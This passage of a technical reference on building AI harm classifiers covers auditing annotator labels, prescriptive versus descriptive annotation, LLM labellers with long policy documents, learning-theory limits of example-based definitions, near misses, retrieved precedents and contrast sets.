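OpenAI encountered the base-rate problem when it checked its annotators' work. The obvious check, in which an expert relabels a random sample and counts how often the annotator agrees, can miss errors on rare harms. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of user prompts. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain no self-harm about two times in three, and an annotator who couldn't recognise self-harm would then get a perfect score.

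For each category, the auditors took 10 texts that the annotators had labelled as undesired and 10 that the current model had given a probability above 50% of being undesired. The first 10 reveal the annotators' false positives, and the second 10 give some idea of what the annotators missed. The auditors relabelled all 20 texts and computed the annotators' F1 score, treating their own labels as correct.

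Here is an invented example. The auditor confirms nine of the ten texts that the annotators flagged. Among the ten high-scoring texts, the auditor finds eight that belong to the category, of which the annotators had marked five. The annotators then have 14 correct flags, one false flag and three misses, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 14}{2 \times 14 + 1 + 3} = 0.875.$$

The harmless texts that everyone correctly ignored don't appear in the formula, so they can't inflate the score. Separate scores for each category also helped OpenAI decide which annotators to retrain, and on what. But twenty texts is a small sample, so one different verdict would noticeably change the score. The audit finds misses only among texts that the existing model already rates as possibly harmful, so a new type of scam that both the annotators and the model miss won't be among the twenty.

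OpenAI also cross-checked its training data using two models, each trained on a different half, much as the Qwen team later did to find "controversial" texts. If a model's label for a text differed from the existing one, OpenAI listed the text as possibly mislabelled. Auditors checked a random sample of the list, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled the whole list. This method works well for scattered mistakes but badly for mistakes that annotators made throughout the data, because both models will have learned them.

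### One rule or many opinions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that whether disagreement between labellers is a defect depends on what the labels are for. Under a prescriptive aim, labellers apply one view, which the guideline spells out. If two of them disagree, either someone misapplied the guideline or the guideline is inadequate, and both are problems to fix. Under a descriptive aim, labellers give their own opinions, as in a detailed survey, and their disagreement may be what the researcher wants to know. Röttger and colleagues say that most projects never choose between these aims, and end up with data that neither records a range of opinions properly nor applies one rule consistently.

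Their experiment shows how much the choice matters. They randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. (Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, extends the idea of kappa to more than two labellers.)

| Question to the labellers | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel that the post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
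| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The middle row is the most relevant to harm categories, because most of the published categories in the previous section are about as short as the definition used there. Labellers in that row had a definition and a question about criteria, but agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal feelings. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that people with a short definition largely fall back on their own views.

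The experiment covers only one topic and 200 posts, and it can't show which part of the detailed guidelines (the length, the examples or the rulings) made the difference. It also measures only agreement, and twenty people would presumably agree just as well on a detailed guideline with a poorly chosen boundary.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known dataset with a descriptive aim. One part of it has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. All 123 raters, from a range of ages and ethnic groups in the United States, rated every conversation. The researchers dropped 19 of them for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same answer throughout, which left 104. Each rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" counted as that rater judging it unsafe.

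Trust-and-safety experts labelled the same conversations. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of them: 30% were unsafe only to the expert, and 4% only to the crowd. This looks much more like two standards than like random error, which would probably have been less lopsided. For a company that wants to enforce the experts' policy, the crowd missed a lot of unsafe conversations. If the aim is to find out what the public considers unsafe, the experts are unusually strict. (The conversations were deliberately provocative, so we shouldn't expect a 34% gap on ordinary traffic.)

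Descriptive labels are harder to check, because there is no right answer to compare them with. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate sincere differences of belief from careless ratings, bad questions or confusing conversations. Someone who rates all 350 conversations as safe may not be reading them, or may sincerely think they are all safe.

In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people graded prompts on a four-point scale of harm. Among 945 pairs of labels for the same prompts, both people chose "completely harmful" in 23.9% and "completely safe" in 15.6%. When they disagreed, they were usually only one grade apart. Even a one-grade difference can matter to a company that must either block or allow a text, because the two grades may fall on opposite sides of its cutoff.

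*PluriHarms* (2026) goes further and treats disagreement as information that safety models should predict. It reports that models predict people's judgments of harm significantly better when they adapt to the individual than when they aim for a consensus. Personalising output classifiers in the same way has some appeal for rude language, since the person who reads the output is also the person it may offend. It makes much less sense for scams, because the user who asks for the fake bank message may be comfortable with it, but the harm falls on whoever receives it.

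An output classifier that blocks text therefore needs prescriptive labels, because it must give one verdict for each text. Descriptive data is still useful earlier, when the company decides what the rule should be. If a hundred people split evenly over the con artist's phone script in the novel, rewording the guideline won't make them share an opinion. The company can still choose a rule and have labellers apply it, knowing roughly how many people will disagree with the result.

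### Long definitions and LLM labellers

Berlin and Swanda argue that a prescriptive guideline detailed enough to settle most edge cases is too much for human labellers to keep in mind, so they fall back on intuition. Their solution is to have LLMs read the full document each time they label something. Both researchers work for Cisco's AI Defense group, so they have a commercial interest in automated labelling. They haven't released the documents, which contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour, so outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly.

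In the first experiment, people and LLMs used Cisco's long definitions to judge 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Berlin and Swanda then counted how often three people did not all agree on the user's intent, and did the same for GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1.

| Category | Split verdicts per 1,000, three people | Split verdicts per 1,000, three LLMs |
|---|---|---|
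| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Because there were only 392 conversations, the harassment figures amount to about 17 split verdicts among the people and 15 among the LLMs, which is practically no difference. The gap for non-violent crime is much larger, with about 118 split verdicts among the people and 33 among the LLMs, but much of it seems to come from a single question. About 100 of the requests resembled one about how to download a copyrighted film for free. Only one of the four annotators flagged that request, although Cisco's document explicitly lists piracy as covered.

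Berlin and Swanda take the piracy result as evidence that people replace the written rule with their own feeling that piracy isn't really a crime. This is plausible, because the document contained the rule. But a single calibration session might have fixed nearly all of these cases, which would have made the gap between people and LLMs far smaller. The figure of 301 is therefore a poor guide to how trained labellers would perform with a long guideline.

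The researchers also looked at the 91 cases where most of the people disagreed with most of the LLMs. Some annotators had treated the categories as mutually exclusive. They apparently labelled a request for a note insulting a Jewish classmate with slurs as hate speech, and so didn't also mark it as harassment, although it met all three required elements. Others flagged texts that merely sounded harmful, such as death threats without an identifiable target.

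Changing the definition changed many more labels than changing the labeller did. When GPT-5.4 labelled the HarmBench conversations using six different definitions of non-violent crime, any two sets of labels (one set per definition, plus the human labels) disagreed on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. For hate speech, the range was only 3 to 20. The central cases of hate speech are fairly similar, whereas "non-violent crime" could cover anything from piracy to making drugs, and a one-paragraph definition doesn't settle which of these count.

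The second experiment used WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. For each category, the researchers took 200 conversations that Cisco's system had flagged as suspect and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless, then weighted the results to match normal traffic. Six LLMs labelled each conversation twice, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the long document. The long documents reduced disagreement between models by "up to 57×". The table shows that case and three others, measured as disagreements with Opus 4.6 per 1,000 conversations.

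| Model | Label | Paragraph | Long document | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 | 57-fold |
| GPT-5.4 | Harassment, content | 47.2 | 1.5 | 31-fold |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Harassment, intent | 40.4 | 5.9 | 7-fold |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5-fold |

The ratio of 57 is the best of 30 comparisons, and its denominator is tiny (0.4, with a margin of error of 0.3). The improvement for hate speech in the last row is well within the margins of error. But disagreement fell in every comparison, and the reductions for harassment are too large to be due to chance. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, improved less because it often responded to harmful keywords without applying the exclusions that followed them. Nearly all its disagreements with Opus were cases where it flagged too much.

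Another reason for caution is that the long documents contain many exclusions, for instance for fiction without a real target, which make LLMs flag fewer texts. Flagging less reduces disagreement even if the labels are worthless. Two labellers who each flag a random 2% of texts disagree on about 39 per 1,000. If each flags a random 0.1%, they disagree on about 2 per 1,000, yet kappa is zero in both cases. Cisco's LLMs presumably weren't flagging at random, but we can't tell from disagreements per thousand whether they judged better or only flagged less, and Berlin and Swanda don't report kappa.

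The weighting suggests that fewer flags explain at least part of the result. The suspected harassment conversations make up only 0.88% of the weighted total, so they can account for at most 8.8 of the 22.9 disagreements in the top row. The other 14 or more must come from conversations that Cisco's system had classified as harmless. With the paragraph definition, one of the two models was evidently flagging a fair number of these, and with the long document this nearly stopped. That is a real gain for a company whose customers complain about false alarms, but it is less clear that the LLMs got much better at agreeing on the hard cases.

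### When labellers agree and are wrong

All of these results concern agreement, which sets no maximum on labellers' error rate, since two labellers who always agree could both be wrong every time. Disagreement does set a minimum. If a text has one correct label and two labellers give it different ones, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* found that pairs of LLMs gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples from BeaverTails, a dataset of question-and-answer pairs labelled for safety. If every sample has one correct label, the LLMs in a typical pair mislabel at least 5–10% of the samples on average.

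Agreement between labellers is stronger evidence that their labels are correct when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three labellers each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will split on 270 of every 1,000 texts and be unanimously wrong on one. If they all make the same mistakes, they will never split, but they will be unanimously wrong on 100. The second group would look far better if judged by how often its labellers split, although they are no more accurate.

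LLMs may well resemble the second group. They learn from overlapping text, and their developers use similar methods to teach them what is harmful. Berlin and Swanda used models from three companies for this reason, but concede that models of the same generation may still share biases that comparing them wouldn't reveal. The BeaverTails result is some evidence against a complete overlap, since even models from the same family often disagreed. It doesn't show how many mistakes the models share on the 80–90% of samples where a pair agreed.

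*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) illustrates the risk. It found that LLMs agreed with each other more than human annotators did when labelling social media posts about a US election, and it recommends taking the majority vote of different LLMs. Majority voting labelled 59.62% of the posts in its final dataset as containing some kind of harmful content, and the paper concludes that such content is widespread. If the LLMs all tend to mistake heated political posts for harmful ones, that figure is too high, and majority voting wouldn't correct it.

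A good defence of LLM labelling is that, under a prescriptive aim, the correct label is whatever the document implies, so labellers only need to read carefully, which LLMs do well. People and LLMs also tend to make different mistakes, so agreement between them is stronger evidence that a label is correct than agreement among LLMs. Cisco has some evidence of this kind for non-violent crime, where GPT-5.4's labels were closer to the human labels under the long document than under any shorter definition.

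This reply covers mistakes in applying the document but not mistakes in the document itself. Cisco's first harassment definition, which excluded political criticism, is an example of the second kind. It missed 26 examples on HarmBench, and all four human annotators had labelled 23 of them harassment. LLMs that followed that version faithfully would have agreed with each other and been wrong by the standard Cisco later adopted. After revisions, the F1 score against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.65, but the definition still missed 48% of what the annotators considered harassment. The revisions came from cases where LLMs disagreed, and this process is unlikely to find a rule that is clear but wrong.

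It helps if labellers record the reasons for their labels. Most projects don't ask for this, but *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers note which guidelines they applied to each text. An auditor can then tell whether two people who both passed the novel did so for the same reason, and whether the guideline they relied on makes sense for that text.

A second precaution is to audit a sample of the unanimous labels as well as the disputed ones. If a scam guideline exempts fiction, for example, every labeller might pass a con artist's scene even though it contains a complete phone script that a reader could use. Because nobody disagreed, the text never goes to adjudication or comes up at a calibration session, and it enters the training data as a harmless example with a perfect agreement score.

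## What examples can and cannot define

Even if every text in the training data has the label that the company's policy implies, nearly all the texts the classifier judges will be ones that nobody has labelled. If it could have learned a different rule from the same examples, it may classify some of those texts differently from the policy.

### How an example eliminates rules

In learning theory, a learner's hypothesis class is the set of rules it considers. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes a method for finding every rule in this class that agrees with a given set of positive and negative examples. Each new example eliminates the rules that mislabel it, and the remaining rules make up the version space.

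In a toy version of the scam category, someone scores each text from 1 to 10 for how deceptive it is and for how ready it is to use. The company wants to flag texts that score at least 6 for deceptiveness and at least 4 for readiness. The learner is given the form of the rule, "at least $a$ and at least $b$", but not the two numbers, so its hypothesis class contains $10 \times 10 = 100$ rules.

The learner first sees a harmful text with scores (6,4), such as a half-finished bank message with a blank where the link should go. A rule with $a$ above 6 or $b$ above 4 would miss this text. That leaves six values for $a$ and four for $b$, or 24 rules. The true rule is the strictest of these, and the other 23 are too broad.

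More positive examples can't eliminate any of the 23, because every harmful text scores at least 6 on one scale and at least 4 on the other, so all 24 rules flag it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) makes the same point in general terms. If a learner guesses too broad a category, no positive example will contradict the guess.

### Learning from positive examples alone

E. Mark Gold studied this problem in 1967. He wanted to know how a child could learn a grammar from correct sentences, but he defined a language as any set of strings over a finite alphabet, so a harm category counts as one too. In Gold's model, the learner receives an endless sequence of strings from the target language that includes every string in the language at least once. It guesses the language after each string. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some finite point on, its guesses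 are all the same and correct.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives the exact statement of Gold's main negative result. Take any class of languages that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. Then no computable learner can identify every language in the class in the limit from positive examples. (Strictly, Gold proved this for sequences that a computer program could generate, and for learners that name a language by giving a program that lists its strings.)

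The proof that Johnson presents works for any endless chain of ever broader categories, plus one category that combines them all. Imagine an endless list of scam tricks. Category 1 covers the first trick, category 2 covers the first two, and so on, and a final category covers every trick. An adversary shows the learner examples of the first trick until it settles on category 1, then adds examples of the second trick until it settles on category 2, and continues like this. The learner can go wrong in three ways:

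- It changes its guess forever, and so never identifies the category of all tricks.
- It stops at category 5, say, although the adversary has started to show it the sixth trick.
- It jumps to the category of all tricks after seeing only some of them. The adversary then shows it nothing but those tricks, and its guess stays too broad.

Negative examples solve this problem. The learner can guess that the category includes all tricks until a negative example contradicts this, and from then on guess the narrowest category that fits the examples. Gold showed that learners can identify a far larger range of languages from labelled positive and negative examples than from positive examples alone, though still not every language whose membership a computer can check.

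Readers can easily overstate what Gold's theorem implies, both for child language learning and for classifiers. Johnson points out that Gold's learner has unlimited time but must succeed on every possible sequence of examples, however strange. Johnson also compares the theorem's relevance to child language learning with the relevance of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to pocket calculators, which work fine because the unprovable truths don't come up.

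Positive examples alone can also be enough if the learner always picks the narrowest rule that fits. In the scam grid, such a learner would find the true rule from the single borderline text at (6,4). But if its only positive example were instead a polished scam at (9,9), it would flag just 4 of the 35 harmful score pairs.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) contains the result closest to output classifiers. It considers a detector that must decide whether an LLM ever produces incorrect statements, and proves that a detector trained only on correct statements can do this, in the limit, for exactly those collections of languages that a learner can identify in Gold's sense. If the detector also gets labelled incorrect statements, it can do this for every countable collection.

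Karbasi and colleagues' conclusion that negative examples are "fundamentally necessary" is too strong. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that positive examples suffice if each language in the class has a finite set of telltale strings that no narrower language in the class also contains. One of the paper's own illustrations seems to meet this condition. The paper claims that no detector exists for a collection in which the $i$-th language consists of all multiples of $i$. But a learner that guesses "all multiples of the smallest number so far" ends up right, because $i$ itself eventually appears in the sequence. The paper's theorem still shows that negative examples help in a great many cases, but it doesn't establish how many of them a detector needs or which ones to choose.

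### Near misses

The choice of negatives matters a lot in the scam grid. Suppose the learner has seen the positive at (6,4) and now sees a harmless soup recipe, which scores (1,1). The recipe eliminates only the rule "at least 1 and at least 1", which flags everything. The 23 remaining rules still give conflicting labels for 64 of the 100 possible score pairs, and more recipes with the same scores wouldn't eliminate any of them.

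Suppose someone edits the half-finished bank message in two ways. One version names the sender as a vague "accounts team" instead of the bank, which lowers its deceptiveness to 5. The other keeps the bank's name but drops the request for a password, which lowers its readiness to 3. Both versions are harmless under the company's rule. The first, at (5,4), eliminates every remaining rule with $a$ of 5 or less, and the second, at (6,3), eliminates every remaining rule with $b$ of 3 or less.

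| Examples so far | Rules left |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Positive (6,4) | 24 |
| Positive (6,4), recipe (1,1) | 23 |
| Positive (6,4), edited message (5,4) | 4 |
| Positive (6,4), edited messages (5,4) and (6,3) | 1 |

Patrick Winston, who wrote a program in 1970 that learned concepts from structures of toy blocks, called a negative example of this kind a near miss. A near miss differs from the concept in only a few respects, ideally one. His standard example was an arch, in which two upright blocks support a third. The program starts with one arch as its model. It then sees the same blocks without the support relations, labelled as not an arch, and concludes that an arch must have those relations. When it sees an arch-like structure in which the uprights touch, also labelled as not an arch, it concludes that the uprights must not touch. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *Learning* stresses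 that the program learns something definite from each example, without 10,000 trials.

This works so well only if the near miss differs from the positive in one way. A harmless text at (5,3) is also very close to the positive at (6,4), but the learner can't tell whether its lower deceptiveness or its lower readiness makes it harmless, and 9 rules remain. The positive has to be close to the boundary as well. If we keep both near misses but replace the positive with the polished scam at (9,9), 58 rules remain. A company that collects only blatant positives will therefore leave the boundary poorly defined, even if its boundary negatives are excellent.

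Near misses are the most informative examples, but labellers are also most likely to disagree about them, as with the contractors' subtle rewrites in Redwood's data. In a version space, a single wrong label permanently eliminates the true rule. If a labeller marks the (5,4) message as harmful, for example, the learner has five rules left after the (6,3) message, all of them wrong. Real classifiers learn by adjusting to many examples at once, so one bad label does much less damage, but a consistent misreading of the guideline would still move the boundary. It makes sense to spend most of the adjudication budget on near misses.

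### How many examples a category needs

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this kind of counting into a general measure. They imagine a helpful teacher who knows the right rule and chooses examples so that no other rule in the hypothesis class fits them. For each rule, we find the smallest set of examples that does this. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the size of that set for the rule that needs the most examples. In symbols, if $C$ is the class and $T(c)$ contains all the sets of examples that single out the rule $c$, then

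$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|.$$

The scam grid has a teaching dimension of 3. One positive example can eliminate all the rules that are too strict, but no single negative example can determine both $a$ and $b$. Goldman and Kearns consider a similar case, where the category is a box with an upper and a lower limit on each score. Teaching a box takes $2 + 2d$ examples for $d$ scores, or six for two scores.

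Their result for categories with several required elements is more useful for harm policies. Cisco's harassment category, for example, has three required elements, which can be treated as yes-or-no features in a longer list of features that might matter. If the learner knows that the category requires some combination of features to be present, four examples are enough to show which ones. The positive example has only the three required features, which shows that the others aren't needed. Each of the three near misses lacks only one required feature, a different one each time, which shows that the missing feature is needed. A policy team could apply this by writing one near miss for every element in its definition.

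A learner can need far fewer examples when they are well chosen than when they are random. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways to learn a single threshold on a line. With $n$ random examples, the learner's error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. If the learner can choose which examples to have labelled, the error roughly halves with each one. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs two examples, one on either side of it.

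A teacher has to know the right answer to teach with examples, and a company often doesn't. It may have no view on whether a half-finished bank message is harmful until someone brings one to a calibration session. The company then has to decide how to classify that near miss before using it as an example for others.

Teaching dimension also depends on the hypothesis class. Goldman and Kearns describe a class with one rule that flags everything, plus, for each text, a rule that flags everything except that text. To teach "flag everything", the teacher must show every text, because any text left out could be the exception. For the same reason, if we let the learner in the scam grid consider rules with one arbitrary exception, the number of examples needed to teach the true rule rises from 3 to 100, one for each pair of scores.

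### The objection that any list fits endlessly many rules

So far the learner has known the form of the rule in advance. Two philosophical arguments suggest that without this knowledge, examples define nothing.

In the 1950s Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but under the second rule any emerald first examined after the date would be blue. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is still doing the same thing. All his earlier answers fit the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that".

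The same problem can arise for harm categories in a much less contrived way. If all the labelled scams imitate banks or parcel services, they fit both "help with scams" and "help with scams that imitate a company". Only the first rule covers a request for messages to use in a romance scam.

If any set of score pairs in the grid could be the harm category, there are $2^{100}$ possible categories. The three examples that singled out one rule earlier now leave $2^{97}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{29}$. For each of the 97 unlabeled score pairs, exactly half of the remaining categories flag it, so the three labels give the learner no information about how to classify it.

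The standard reply is that no learner starts without assumptions. Mitchell's method generalises only because its hypothesis class excludes most conceivable rules. According to course notes from the University of Regina, the method's bias comes entirely from the rules it can represent. People have assumptions too. Most of us would never consider "grue" or the pupil's rule unprompted, and we share enough of these assumptions to learn words from a handful of examples.

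A written rule can supply further assumptions. If the company writes that a scam has to deceive a target and be usable, the learner knows which two scores matter and that higher scores are worse. The examples then only have to fix the thresholds. They suit this task because it is hard to describe "ready enough to use" in words but easy to show two drafts on either side of the line. Wittgenstein would object that the written rule needs interpreting as well, and open texture means that some of its terms will always have doubtful cases. But the company only needs its labellers and its classifier to apply the rule in the same way nearly all the time, and it can check whether they do.

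The reply is much weaker for neural networks. In Mitchell's method, the designer writes down the hypothesis class and can count the rules that remain, but nobody can do that for a neural network. A large network can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so its hypothesis class is closer to the $2^{100}$ categories than to the 100 rules. How it classifies new texts depends on which rules its architecture, earlier training and training procedure favor. No one has written these tendencies down, though they are often sensible, which is why classifiers work at all.

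A near miss therefore doesn't restrict the category as reliably for a network as it does in the grid. After training on the harmless message at (5,4), the network might treat it as an isolated exception and go on flagging messages at (5,5). An accompanying rule doesn't fully restrict the network either, because the model may skip parts of it, as GPT-5.4 Nano often did with Cisco's exclusions. Networks may still usually learn the right category, but a good set of examples can't guarantee it, so the developers have to test what the network learned.

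### Examples in the prompt

A developer can give a classifier examples without training it on them. For instance, the written policy that gpt-oss-safeguard takes as input can include labelled examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* is partly for policy writers who want to test a policy's boundaries, and it gives advice on the prompt's structure and length. Length matters because the model processes every example again for each text it classifies.

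When there is room for only a few examples, it seems wasteful to include harmless ones that are far from the boundary. *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a documentation page from Groq, which hosts the model, has a sample policy for detecting prompt injection that includes such an example. It is a request for a Python script that processes CSV files, labeled harmless with the reason "Normal programming assistance request". The example may be there mainly to show the model the answer format, which is a good purpose, but a student's question about how prompt injection works would show the format equally well and also help define the boundary.

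The published figures for gpt-oss-safeguard don't show how much such examples help, because they compare models rather than prompts with and without examples. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% accuracy on a test with multiple policies, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model of the same size and 52.2% for a classifier that OpenAI uses internally. The gain of about 14 points over the general-purpose model suggests that training a model to apply policies is worthwhile.

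Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, compared prompts for writing answers rather than classifying them. They took questions from Reddit and a cooking forum, and used the highest-rated answer to each as the positive example and the lowest-rated as the negative. In one version, they also had the model describe what set the good answers apart from the bad ones before it wrote its own. On the Reddit questions, ChatGPT with ordinary positive examples did better than ChatGPT with no examples in about 64% of cases. With positives, negatives and its own description of the difference, it did better in 76%.

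Gao and Das also tested the description and the paired examples separately. The examples alone often did better than the description alone, and the combination was usually best, which fits the idea that a rule and examples supply different information. But the evidence is fairly weak for our purpose because the models are old, automated measures scored the answers, and the negatives were merely unpopular answers. On the cooking questions, the combination improved one similarity score by only about 0.01. Near misses might help more or less when a model has to decide whether a staff exercise counts as a scam, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

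### Retrieving precedents

A prompt has room for only a few examples, but a company may have thousands of past rulings. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Meta that keeps labelled examples in a searchable library. For each new text, the system retrieves relevant examples and gives them to an LLM, which classifies the text. If the classifier gets something wrong, the company can add an example to the library straight away without retraining the model. Chen and colleagues call this "semantic hotfixing". They report that Class-RAG outperformed a fine-tuned model at classifying texts and resisting adversarial attacks, and that it improved as the library grew.

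Retrieval partly solves the problem of choosing examples in advance, since the system can look for near misses to each text it classifies. If the library has a ruling on a fake scam message for staff, the system will probably retrieve it for the next such message. But the similarity measure may match a leaflet that quotes scam messages to the scam messages themselves, and the LLM would then see mostly harmful precedents for a harmless text. The library needs other such leaflets, so someone still has to think of the boundary negatives.

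A case repository extends the comparison with legal precedent by recording the reasons for each ruling. A judge who doesn't want to follow an earlier case has to name a relevant difference, and a policy team can do the same. For example, the team might rule that a scene with a con artist is acceptable because the phone script stops before the request for money. That precedent wouldn't cover a later scene with a complete script, because the reason for the ruling wouldn't apply.

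Reasons also make an example more informative. The harmless text at (5,3) left 9 rules in the grid, because the learner couldn't tell which score made it harmless. If the ruling includes the reason that the text isn't deceptive enough, $a$ has to be 6, and only 4 rules are left. But precedents accumulate and start to conflict. Courts handle this with appeals and a hierarchy, and a company would need some equivalent, even if it is only one person whose ruling is final.

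### Choosing between rules and examples

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the main trade-off of training a classifier on examples. The classifier can be accurate, fast and cheap to run, but collecting enough examples takes time and money, and changing the policy means retraining it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* puts the number of examples in the thousands, and says gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy, suits cases where accurate, explainable labels matter more than speed. The table extends the comparison to the other methods.

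| Method | Cost to set up | Cost per text | Changing the category | Explaining a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on examples | High | Low | Relabel and retrain | Usually just a score |
| Written rule that an LLM reads | Low | High | Edit the rule | The LLM can cite a clause |
| Retrieved precedents | Medium | High | Add or relabel a case | A reviewer can read the precedents |
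| Written rule with near misses in the prompt | Low to medium | Slightly higher than for the rule alone | Edit the rule and check every example | The LLM can cite a clause or a similar example |

The explanations may not show how the LLM reached its verdict. It may cite a clause it didn't use, or read a retrieved precedent without relying on it. Even so, the explanations give a customer whose leaflet is blocked a specific clause or precedent to dispute, which a score of 0.83 does not.

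For most harm categories, a rule with near misses looks like the best place to start. It requires little more than a rule alone, and the company can later use the same system to label training data for a faster classifier. But the company has to keep the rule and the examples consistent. Suppose it raises the deceptiveness threshold from 6 to 7 but leaves the half-finished bank message at (6,4) listed as harmful in the prompt. That example now contradicts the rule, which permits the message. Unless the policy states which takes priority, the verdict on similar messages will depend on how the LLM happens to resolve the conflict.

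## Contrast sets: changing a text just enough to change its label

A contrast set is a small group of texts made by slightly changing one text, usually so that the correct label changes. It applies the idea of a near miss from the toy grid to real sentences. For example, a fake bank message and the same message with a harmless ending form a contrast set of two, called a contrast pair. Researchers use contrast sets to test and train classifiers, but the case for using them in testing is much stronger.

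### Definition and contrast consistency

The standard definition comes from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They start from a text $x$, the pivot. Let $d$ measure how different two texts are, and let $\epsilon$ be a small number. The local decision boundary around $x$ is the set of all nearby texts $x'$ with their correct labels $y'$:

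$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}.$$

A contrast set is any sample from this set. Usually the people who build it pick texts whose correct label differs from the pivot's.

The definition is less exact than it looks, because nobody has a good $d$ for language. Counting changed words doesn't work, since adding "never" can reverse a message's meaning and a complete paraphrase can preserve it. Gardner and colleagues therefore let experts judge which texts are close to the pivot and which are worth including.

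A classifier's contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it labels every member correctly. Gardner and colleagues count the pivot as a member in their experiments. Here is how several classifiers would do on 100 contrast pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless text.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Both right | Same label for both | Both wrong | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
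| Right on 90 harmful and 90 harmless texts, mistakes in different pairs | 90% | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Right on 90 harmful and 90 harmless texts, mistakes in the same pairs | 90% | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| Keyword rule that flags everything | 50% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Coin flip (on average) | 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25% |

The keyword rule and the coin flip have the same accuracy, but the keyword rule gives both texts in a pair the same label, so it never gets both right and its consistency is zero. Any classifier that is wrong about exactly one text in a pair has also given both the same label. A classifier that is wrong about both has swapped their labels, which should be unusual.

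For pairs, consistency has a simple relation to the error rates from the start of this reference. Recall $R$ counts the pairs in which the classifier is right on both texts or flags both. The false-positive rate $F$ counts the pairs in which it flags both or gets both wrong. If we subtract one from the other, the pairs in which it flags both cancel out. With $r$ for the share of pairs in which it gets both wrong, this gives

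$$\text{consistency} = R - F + r.$$

The first classifier in the table has a consistency on pairs of $0.9 - 0.1 + 0 = 0.8$. Since $r$ is usually small, consistency is roughly recall minus the false-positive rate.

Larger sets are harder to get entirely right. If a classifier is right on 90% of texts and its mistakes are independent, its consistency is 81% on pairs but only 59% on sets of five. Consistency scores from benchmarks with different set sizes therefore aren't comparable.

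### What the first contrast sets found

Gardner and colleagues worried that ordinary test sets share the gaps in their training data. Their example is SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The word "cat" almost never appears in examples where the second sentence does follow. A model can treat "cat" as a sign that the sentence doesn't follow, and the test set won't expose the mistake because it has the same gap. The same would happen to a scam classifier if no harmless text in its training or test data mentioned a bank.

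They built contrast sets for ten existing datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The scores below are percentages, but the measure varies by dataset (accuracy for some, F1 or exact matches for others).

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
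| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions about who or what a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a described effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
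| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

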